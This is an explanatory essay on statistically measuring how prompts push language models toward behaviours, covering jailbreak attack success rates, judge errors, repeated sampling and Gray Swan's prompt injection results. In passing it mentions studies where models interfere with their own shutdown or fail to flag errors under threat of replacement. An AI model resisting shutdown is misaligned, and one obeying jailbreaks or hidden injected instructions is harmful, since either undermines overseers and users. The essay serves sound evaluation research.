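# Measuring how strongly an input pushes a language model toward a behavior

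## What it means for an input to push a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, such as a question or a long task with documents attached, and it produces an output. Changing the prompt changes what the model is likely to produce, and some of those changes matter for safety. For example, a hard deadline in the prompt may make a model more likely to cheat on a programming task, and a model that first rejects a user's wrong answer may accept it when the user confidently repeats it. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers try to measure these effects. Their results are hard to compare, partly because a model's output varies randomly even when the prompt stays the same.

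### From prompt to output

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. A token *i* with logit zᵢ gets

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that ends the output. This drawing is sampling.

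Suppose a reply will almost certainly open with either "Sorry", which has a logit of 4, or "Sure", which has a logit of 2. At temperature 1, "Sure" has a probability of about 12%. That falls to about 2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 27% at temperature 2, because a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Since each token depends on all the tokens before it, sampling an unlikely first token can lead the model to comply when it would otherwise have refused.

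At temperature 0 the formula is undefined, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest logit. Even so, the same prompt often gives different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the main cause to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The logits therefore shift slightly from run to run, which is enough to change which token has the highest logit when two are nearly tied.

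Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* tells developers to expect a little variation at temperature 0. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not remove this variation, and Google Cloud promises only a best effort at repeating the response. People who run a model on their own machines can get more repeatable outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable outputs for a given seed even above temperature 0, but runs about a third slower on average.

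This variation sometimes changes how far a model complies with a harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. Most of the differences were only in wording, but averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests received more than one verdict (refused, partly complied, complied) across five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. The rates may well differ for models larger than these, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, but a single output is still a weak basis for describing how any model responds to a prompt.

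### Behavior, judge and elicitation probability

We want to know the chance that a prompt leads a model to show a behavior. A behavior is a property that a fixed rule can mark as present or absent in an output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write it as a function that returns 1 or 0 for every possible output. A judge applies the rule. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches for a phrase, or, most often now, another language model with written instructions.

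Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance its name, elicitation probability, and its formula:

p(x) = E[1(B(o) = 1)], with o drawn from the model's outputs to x

Here x is the input, o is one sampled output, and B(o) is the verdict, 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The symbol 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all possible outputs, weighted by their probability. If p(x) is 0.05, one output in twenty shows the behavior on average. p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it can differ between two prompts that have so far produced only refusals.

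This probability concerns one input. Wu and Hilton instead study the chance that an input drawn at random from a collection triggers the behavior when the model always picks its top-scoring token. The two are easy to confuse when only an overall rate is reported. A rate of 1% over a collection of prompts could mean that 1% of the prompts trigger the behavior every time, or that every prompt triggers it 1% of the time, and a developer would need to respond differently to each.

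### Pressure needs a baseline

A high p(x) is not evidence that anything in x pushed the model, because the model might have behaved that way regardless. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a test in which a model summarizes security alerts and ought to flag an incorrect automated decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to flag it in 5,142 of 5,204 outputs, or 99%. That figure covers versions of the test that threatened the AI with replacement and versions that did not, so a high failure rate in the threatening versions alone would not show that the threat had a powerful effect. The researchers also note that some failures in this test may come from confusion about the task.

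Measuring how strongly an input pushes a model requires comparing it with a baseline input, which is matched to it but lacks the element under study. Pressure is the change in elicitation probability from the baseline input to the input of interest. It can be negative, for example when a warning in the prompt makes the model less likely to cheat. Calling this change "pressure" doesn't imply anything about what happens inside the model.

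*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues for such controls using the history of research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams reported that apes had learned sign language, based largely on striking anecdotes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of one chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the "right" signs. Decades earlier, the horse Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to a trainer's unconscious cues. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote, and too few control conditions, in research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. They don't dismiss the possibility, but argue that a vivid transcript doesn't rule out more mundane explanations.

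A contrast can rule out some of those explanations. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to elicit this behavior. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, the model may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or a sufficiently contrived scenario may be able to lead it into almost any behavior. Either explanation is consistent with a high rate of interference. Running the scenario with and without the threat to the model helps to tell them apart, because the threat has a special role only in the first explanation.

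The comparison then depends on how closely the two prompts match apart from the input being tested. Deleting a three-paragraph threat also makes the prompt three paragraphs shorter, and length alone can matter. Järviniemi and colleagues found that irrelevant filler raised the rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's models and lowered it in Meta's. A better baseline would replace the threat with neutral text of similar length. No baseline is neutral in every respect, so researchers have reason to publish the one they chose.

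### Three scales for the same change

If one input raises the elicitation probability from 1% to 5% and another raises it from 50% to 54%, whether the two pushes are equally strong depends on the scale. Both inputs raise the probability by four percentage points. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 5 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. A third scale uses odds, p/(1−p), which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5%, for example, is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the odds ratio, which is about 5.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, so the change in log-odds is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

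| Change in probability | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 points | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.65 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 points | 1.08 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 points | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 1.02 | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the odds ratio because they regard the changes in the last three rows, from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98%, as roughly equal in size, and only the odds ratio gives them similar values. The plain ratio works well for the first change but badly for the last, where it is only 1.02 even though the share of outputs without the behavior halves, from 4% to 2%. A researcher who used the plain ratio to compare refusals would therefore report a large effect, while one who compared compliance would report almost none from the same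 data. Switching from compliance to refusals only inverts the odds ratio, from 2 to 1/2, so the size of the effect stays the same.

Effects measured in log-odds can also be added without producing an impossible probability. If b is the log-odds on the baseline input and c is the pressure, the new probability is 1/(1 + exp(−b − c)), which stays between 0 and 1 however large c becomes. Adding four percentage points to a probability of 98%, by contrast, would give 102%. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the log-odds of "Sure" equal its logit minus the other token's logit, so an input that increases this difference by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 wherever they started. The link between log-odds and logits is looser for whole replies, because very many different sequences of tokens can show the same behavior.

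Järviniemi and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 2 as, loosely, a doubling of the rate, which is approximately true only for rare behaviors. If the baseline rate is 50%, doubling the odds raises it to 67%.

The case against log-odds starts from harm. If 10,000 people send a request, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% each add 400 harmful outputs on average, and the people on the receiving end have no interest in the odds ratio. Conversely, doubling the odds from a baseline of 0.01% adds about one harmful output in 10,000, while doubling them from 33% adds about 1,700. For severe harms, where a single success may be one too many, Jones and colleagues compute the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n inputs gets one try:

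1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With a hundred inputs at 1% each, this comes to 63%, and at 5% each it is over 99%. The formula requires absolute probabilities, and an odds ratio can't replace them.

Zero counts are another problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. They are also common. In the data of Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-5 showed no misbehavior in ten of the eleven test environments. Analysts handle zeros by adding a small amount to each count or by starting from a statistical prior, but the result can depend heavily on which correction they choose. Suppose the behavior appears in 0 of 100 outputs on the baseline input and 5 of 100 on the other. Adding one half to every count gives an odds ratio of 11.6, while adding one gives 6.3.

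Averaging over prompts can also mislead. If an input raises the rate of a behavior from 10% to 50% on one prompt and from 50% to 90% on another, the odds ratio is 9 for each. But the average rate across the two prompts rises from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of only 5.4.

The usual solution is to report the odds ratio along with the two absolute rates and the counts behind them. Log-odds seem better for studying which features of a prompt move a model, and absolute rates seem better for estimating how much harm to expect. A reader can compute any of the three scales from the two rates, but cannot recover the rates from an odds ratio alone.

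### An input, a model, its settings and a judge

The formula for p(x) averages one judge's verdicts over one model's outputs under particular settings, so it measures a prompt's strength only for that combination of model, settings and judge.

Some leading models no longer let users choose all of those settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. Outside researchers therefore measure these models at whatever sampling settings the company applies. They can still adjust the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The default effort is high on Claude Fable 5.2 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a comparison of the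 two that leaves effort unset changes both the model and the effort level.

The choice of judge can affect the measured rate as much as the prompt does. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 outputs. Llama 3.1 70B marked 5.6% of them as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 8.3%, so changing the judge alone multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Using the same judge throughout does not solve the problem. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless outputs, true rates of 1% and 5% appear as 4.0% and 7.9%. The difference in percentage points barely changes, but the odds ratio drops from 5.2 to 2.1. So when a behavior is rare, the odds scale suits its small probabilities best but is also the scale that false positives distort most.

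Researchers can't observe p(x) directly, so they study it in several ways. Most published figures are attack success rates, which average over many prompts and give the share of harmful goals in a test set that a judge marked as met. Sampling many outputs from a single prompt estimates p(x) itself, but rarer behaviors require more samples. If a developer exposes the model's token probabilities, researchers can detect a shift in them before the behavior has ever occurred. Controlled experiments vary one element of the input at a time to estimate the contrast. For long tasks, resampling from partway through a response can locate the step at which the chance of the behavior changed. Other studies test whether a push on one model family works on another, and whether laboratory results predict what happens in deployment and misuse.

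## Counting successes over a set of prompts

Attack success rates (ASRs) come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They come especially from tests of jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A paper might report that a new jailbreak has an ASR of 65% on some model, compared with 40% for an older one. The gap could arise because the new jailbreak pushes harder, or because of how the researchers counted successes, which requests they tested or which judge they used.

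### From requests to a rate

A test starts with a set of base requests, each stating a harmful goal, such as writing a phishing email. A transformation turns each base request into the prompt the model receives, for example by adding text. In a baseline test, the transformation leaves the request unchanged. The target system (the model, its settings and any standing instructions from the developer) then produces one or more outputs, and a judge marks each as a success or a failure. An aggregation rule combines these verdicts into a single percentage.

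The aggregation rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose researchers sample ten outputs for each of 100 requests, and the judge marks 50 of the 1,000 outputs as successes. The success rate per output is 5%. If a request counts as a success when at least one of its ten outputs succeeds, the rate per request could be anything from 5% (five requests that succeed every time) to 50% (fifty requests that succeed once each).

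Both kinds of percentage are called ASR. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that in jailbreak research it usually means the share of goals met, and that papers often leave the rule unclear. ASR@N is unambiguous. It means the share of goals met at least once in N attempts, so ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal.

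### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates (ASRs) to results from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because of what they imply for future patients, so each figure estimates a survival rate in a wider population, and that wider rate is the estimand. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be unfair no matter how many patients the trial enrolled.

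The same reasoning gives two conditions for comparing ASRs. The estimands must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each ASR must also measure its own estimand accurately, which is measurement validity. Confidence intervals can't establish either condition, because they only describe the variation from a limited sample.

To say what the estimand is, the researchers borrow an idea from computer security, the threat model, and give it a probabilistic form with three parts. The success criteria, s, give the correct verdict on whether an output counts as the undesirable behavior. One can think of s as an expert who applies a written policy without error. The goal distribution, 𝒟, is the population of harmful requests that the test set stands for. The conditions, 𝒞, cover what the attacker knows and can do, including how many attempts are allowed. For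 one attempt with the unaltered request, the estimand is

α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟

where P is a request and L(P) is the target system's output. This is the average elicitation probability over the population of requests, according to a perfect judge. The researchers can compute only an approximation to it, using n test requests and a real judge J:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ)

The ASR can therefore differ from α if the test requests do not represent 𝒟 or if J disagrees with s. A definition of success can also be precise without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining misbehavior as any output that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could measure this perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

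### One attempt against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested their own jailbreak method and a leading alternative on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported attack success rates of 89% for theirs and 31% for the alternative. For their own method, they collected 392 outputs per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if the judge approved that output. For the alternative, they collected one output per request.

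As Chouldechova and colleagues show, this compares something close to an ASR@392 with an ASR@1. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. A weak push can therefore look strong just because it was tried more times. The better-scoring method may still be the stronger one, but these figures don't show it. A fairer test would have given the other method 392 attempts as well.

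A jailbreak can also look stronger than the plain request just because it gets more attempts. A large evaluation by Chu and colleagues in 2024 allowed each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 outputs from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, for each of the same 160 plain requests and got an ASR@50 of 83%. In the original evaluation, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the jailbreaks apparently did worse than repeating the plain request many times.

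Llama 2 is long out of date, so these numbers shouldn't guide anyone's view of current models. With any current model, though, the baseline input still needs as many attempts as the input under study. Otherwise, the difference between the two rates combines the effect of the changed prompt with the effect of extra attempts.

The ranking of two jailbreaks can reverse when test conditions change, even if the requests and the judge stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B, another small and old model. Under the original set-up, the first scored 64% and the second 32%. When the researchers limited both to five candidate outputs per request, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. They caution that the new set-up also changed how the losing method searched for prompts, so the number of outputs doesn't explain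 the whole reversal.

### Requests that break no policy

Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% for plain requests does not mean that Llama 2 gave harmful help in 83% of cases. Chu and colleagues had written ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI companies. On the first attempt, with no jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests. In a few categories the rate was 80% to 94%, which could mean either that the models are very unsafe or that the requests are harmless.

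When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many harmless ones. The "adult content" category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared each of the ten requests on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one request would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

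Most of the ten requests ask whether the model *can* do something, without giving the details it would need to do it. One of the two acceptable requests asks for help producing many social media posts for a political campaign, and Llama 3 responded by asking for more information. A judge that counts this reply as compliance is at best measuring a proxy for what the model would go on to write. The borderline requests are more open to disagreement, because OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" certain activities, and a strict reader could count general advice as a violation.

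Differences in difficulty create a similar problem when researchers compare categories. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a higher ASR for adult content may reflect only the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if each set represented what users ask a deployed system, because the two rates would then describe how often each kind of misbehavior occurs in real use.

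A set of harmful requests can also measure several things at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied HarmBench, a widely used test set, using verdicts on 81 models from a public leaderboard. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests that come with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If all the results reflected a single tendency to refuse, one score per model should be enough to predict which requests that model refuses. The researchers hid a fifth of the verdicts and tried to predict them. Three scores per model, one for each type of request, predicted the hidden verdicts better than the best single-score method, with a prediction error (log loss) of 0.258 against 0.322.

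The copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model memorized it in training. When the researchers removed these requests, separate scores still predicted better, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293). Two models with the same HarmBench total can thus have quite different weaknesses. On three other sets of harmful requests from the same leaderboard, the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which makes it hard to tell one model from another.

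### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose now that the requests are good and each gets one attempt. Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a share α of the outputs, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the ASR that researchers should expect to see:

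E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, both systems have α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following counts for 1,000 outputs from each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
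| Harmful outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful outputs marked as harmful | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless outputs marked as harmful | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the harm from system A and raises more false alarms about system B. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would see no reason to distrust the 14-point gap.

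If researchers know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers estimate the judge's error rates on a sample that people have also labeled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The correction also magnifies noise in the ASR, since dividing by 0.60 turns an error of three percentage points into one of five. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about harm, and no correction is possible.

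Without a correction, the ASR tends to be too high when the behavior is rare and too low when it is common. With system B's error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 75%. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed successes. Most safety testers hope to find rates far below 75%, and at those rates these judge errors would make models look less safe than they are.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labeled sample as on the outputs under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers can't in general carry a judge's error rates over from one AI agent to another, because those rates can depend on the records of the agents' actions that the judge reads. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with chat outputs, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely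 for harmful compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. Correcting a new model's ASR with an old model's error rates could therefore add bias.

False positives also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and each request gets 50 attempts, the judge will count 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5% of the requests as successes even if every attempt fails. This assumes that the errors are independent. Errors concentrated on the same few requests would inflate the rate less.

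If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on outputs to the baseline input and to the input under study, the formula implies that the difference between the two expected ASRs is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. The measured difference is then too small, but it has the right sign. With system B's error rates, a true increase of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. But an input strong enough to change what a model does often also changes how it writes, and the judge's error rates may change with the writing.

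### Changing only the judge

Erez and colleagues measured how much results depend on the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many kinds of adversarial prompts and reports an ASR for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow simple rules, such as searching for phrases that indicate a refusal. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 outputs. They then had a language model, Grok 4.1, judge the same outputs again.

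The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the outputs in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement was highest, at 97%, in a category of misleading claims, and lowest, at about 1%, in one that tests whether models continue offensive text. These percentages measure how many individual verdicts depended on the judge. The ASR can change by less, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

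To find out which judge was more accurate, the researchers used a third one, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of outputs, and Grok agreed on 89%. The gap was far larger in some categories, such as prompts that ask for malicious software, where Garak's judges agreed 21% of the time and Grok 95%. In four categories, however, Garak's simple rules did better than Grok. GPT-5.2 is itself an imperfect standard, since it matched a human annotator, one of the researchers, on 93% of a sample of 200 outputs.

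Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported ASR can be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. They get this figure from the share of outputs on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Some of those disagreements would cancel out, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a typical error.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even wider gap for one family of attacks, those that use translation. Over 150 combinations of request and model, these attacks had an ASR of 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any output without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language-model judge with detailed scoring instructions. They ranked first of eight attacks under the keyword judge and last under the language-model judge. The researchers read the final outputs for one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request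 back into English, which avoids every refusal phrase but doesn't help with the request. The 96.0% figure is clearly wrong, but 2.7% may be wrong too, because the researchers hadn't checked their language-model judge against human labels.

The same team also sampled 100 outputs for each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. The share of requests with at least one output judged successful was 100% with the keyword judge, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with the language model judge and about 42% when one of the researchers read the outputs informally. Some of the outputs judged successful were incoherent text containing words from the request. High temperatures produce more such text, and Chouldechova and colleagues also used a trained classifier as their judge, which is another reason for caution about the 83% they obtained by resampling.

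Human labeling suggests that automated judges are unreliable on the hardest cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares several judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. On plain requests, the same judge could classify 45% of one model's outputs correctly and 58% of another's. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful, the attack with the highest score in one comparison dropped to the lowest. But people labeled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would look better on a full set of outputs. The corrected rates also leave out any harmful outputs that the flagging judge missed.

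In other studies, judges gave different ASRs but largely agreed on comparisons. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a keyword judge and a language-model judge ranked 79 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored outputs, produced with and without a defense. Their ASRs differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they treated half-finished code differently, but the defense lowered the ASR under all four.

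A consistently strict or lenient judge distorts every rate but can preserve their order. Switching to a different kind of judge, however, can reverse the order. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%. Comparisons seem most trustworthy when the outputs on both sides are similar in style, and least trustworthy between different models or very different attacks.

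### What the rate implies about one prompt

Even with perfect requests and a perfect judge, an ASR describes the set of requests, not any single request. ASR@1 estimates the average of p(x), the elicitation probability, over the requests. That average can hide large differences between requests, but it does set some limits. If it is 20%, for instance, at most 40% of the requests can have a p(x) of 50% or higher, though the average doesn't identify which ones.

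Two sets of requests with the same average success rate per attempt can have very different ASRs when the attacker can try again. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR is still 20% after 49 attempts per request. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, ASR rises to more than 99.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they sampled 49 outputs per request from Llama 2 13B Chat under various settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% under nearly all of them, but ASR@49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but over 49 attempts the small new chances raised ASR much more than the losses lowered it.

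The individual results behind an ASR@1 don't help much either, because each request was tried only once. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failure rules out only values of p(x) above 95%. A request that the model refused in the test could still succeed on most later attempts.

A jailbreak's failure on a request is also weak evidence that close variants of it will fail. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested three variants of one jailbreak on 100 HarmBench requests to Mistral 7B. The best variant succeeded on 69 requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88. So another variant succeeded on 19 of the 31 requests where the best one failed. Each variant was run only once per request, so the best variant might also have succeeded on some of those 19 in a second run. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated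 sampling from each prompt.

### When one success is enough

Some red teaming does not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to cases where people use attack success rates as measurements, and note that red teaming often serves as an existence proof. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a serious crime, the developer learns that this is possible and can start fixing it. Whether it happens in 1% or 30% of attempts may affect how urgent the fix is, but not whether the problem exists. Open-ended testing can also find kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to include in a test set.

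An existence proof still depends on a correct verdict, but one output is much easier to judge correctly than 23,000. A person with the right expertise can read that output and check whether the instructions would work and whether the request was really harmful. Most of the errors that distort an ASR remain because nobody has time to check every output this way.

The reverse inference, that a behavior is absent because a test did not find it, is much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low, especially if the team had limited time or access. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result supports a lower rate of harmful outputs. If a model responds harmfully to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, a test of 520 requests is about 14 times as likely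 to find no harmful outputs at the lower rate, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence for that rate. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. In this second case, a single harmful output would favor the higher rate by only about 1.5 to 1.

That single output would still show that the model can produce such a thing, provided that others can reproduce it and it isn't a false positive. But the plain request might have produced the same output if the tester had sent it as many times, so the output wouldn't establish that the prompt pushed the model.

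## Sampling the same prompt many times

To find out how often one prompt succeeds, researchers can send it to the model n times under the same settings and count the k outputs that the judge marks as showing the behavior. The natural estimate of the elicitation probability is k/n. If each output is an independent draw, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k successes:

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

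where p is the elicitation probability and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs succeed.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose 3 of 20 outputs show the behavior, so the estimate is 15%. The formula also shows which other values of p could easily have produced this count. If p were 3.2%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if p were 37.9%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The values in between make up the exact (or Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which includes success rates as different as one in 25 and one in three. With 30 successes in 200 outputs, the estimate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to about 10% to 21%.

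Rare behaviors need far more samples to estimate with the same relative precision. The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p when p is small. The relative precision therefore depends on the expected number of successes, np. A standard error of 20% of p requires about 25 expected successes, which means 2,500 outputs if p is 1% and 250,000 if p is 0.01%.

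Pressure compares two such estimates, so it is affected by the uncertainty in both. Suppose the baseline input succeeds in 3 of 20 outputs and the input under study in 8 of 20. The estimated odds ratio is 3.8, which would be a strong push, but two prompts with the same elicitation probability would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

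### Why more outputs do not replace more prompts

Sampling a thousand outputs from one prompt gives a precise estimate for that prompt but very little information about any other. Suppose again that one in five requests in a population always succeeds and the rest never do, and that a researcher picks ten requests at random and samples 100 outputs from each. All 100 outputs from a given request have the same result, so the 1,000 outputs contain no more information than one output from each request would. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the average success rate, when the correct figure is 12.6 points.

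In general, if the researcher samples n outputs from each of K randomly chosen prompts, the variance of the average success rate is

V/K + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

where V is the variance of p between prompts and E is the average over prompts. Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term. The first depends on the number of prompts, and it's often the larger of the two.

### Growth with the number of attempts

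If one prompt has elicitation probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1%, this chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. For a set of prompts, ASR@N is the average of this chance over the prompts. For a given average p, ASR@N rises fastest when every prompt has the same p. When p varies, the easy prompts tend to succeed early, and further attempts on them add nothing.

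The prompt injection figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 illustrate this. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. According to the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's testing, the security company Gray Swan tested agents that use software tools. It selected attacks that had worked against several models from a fixed pool that expert red teamers had built up in a public arena. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the attack success rates from Anthropic's launch chart: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures and attributes them to Gray Swan's benchmark.

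| Attempts | Reported rate | If every test case had p = 4.7% | If 63% of cases had p = 7.5% and the rest had p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every test case had been equally vulnerable, a hundred attempts would almost always have been enough for a success. The last column shows that a very simple kind of variation in vulnerability fits the reported rates well. The remaining 37% of cases could be immune, or they could succeed once in 100,000 attempts, since either would produce the same three rates. The success rate could keep rising well beyond 63% only if they aren't immune.

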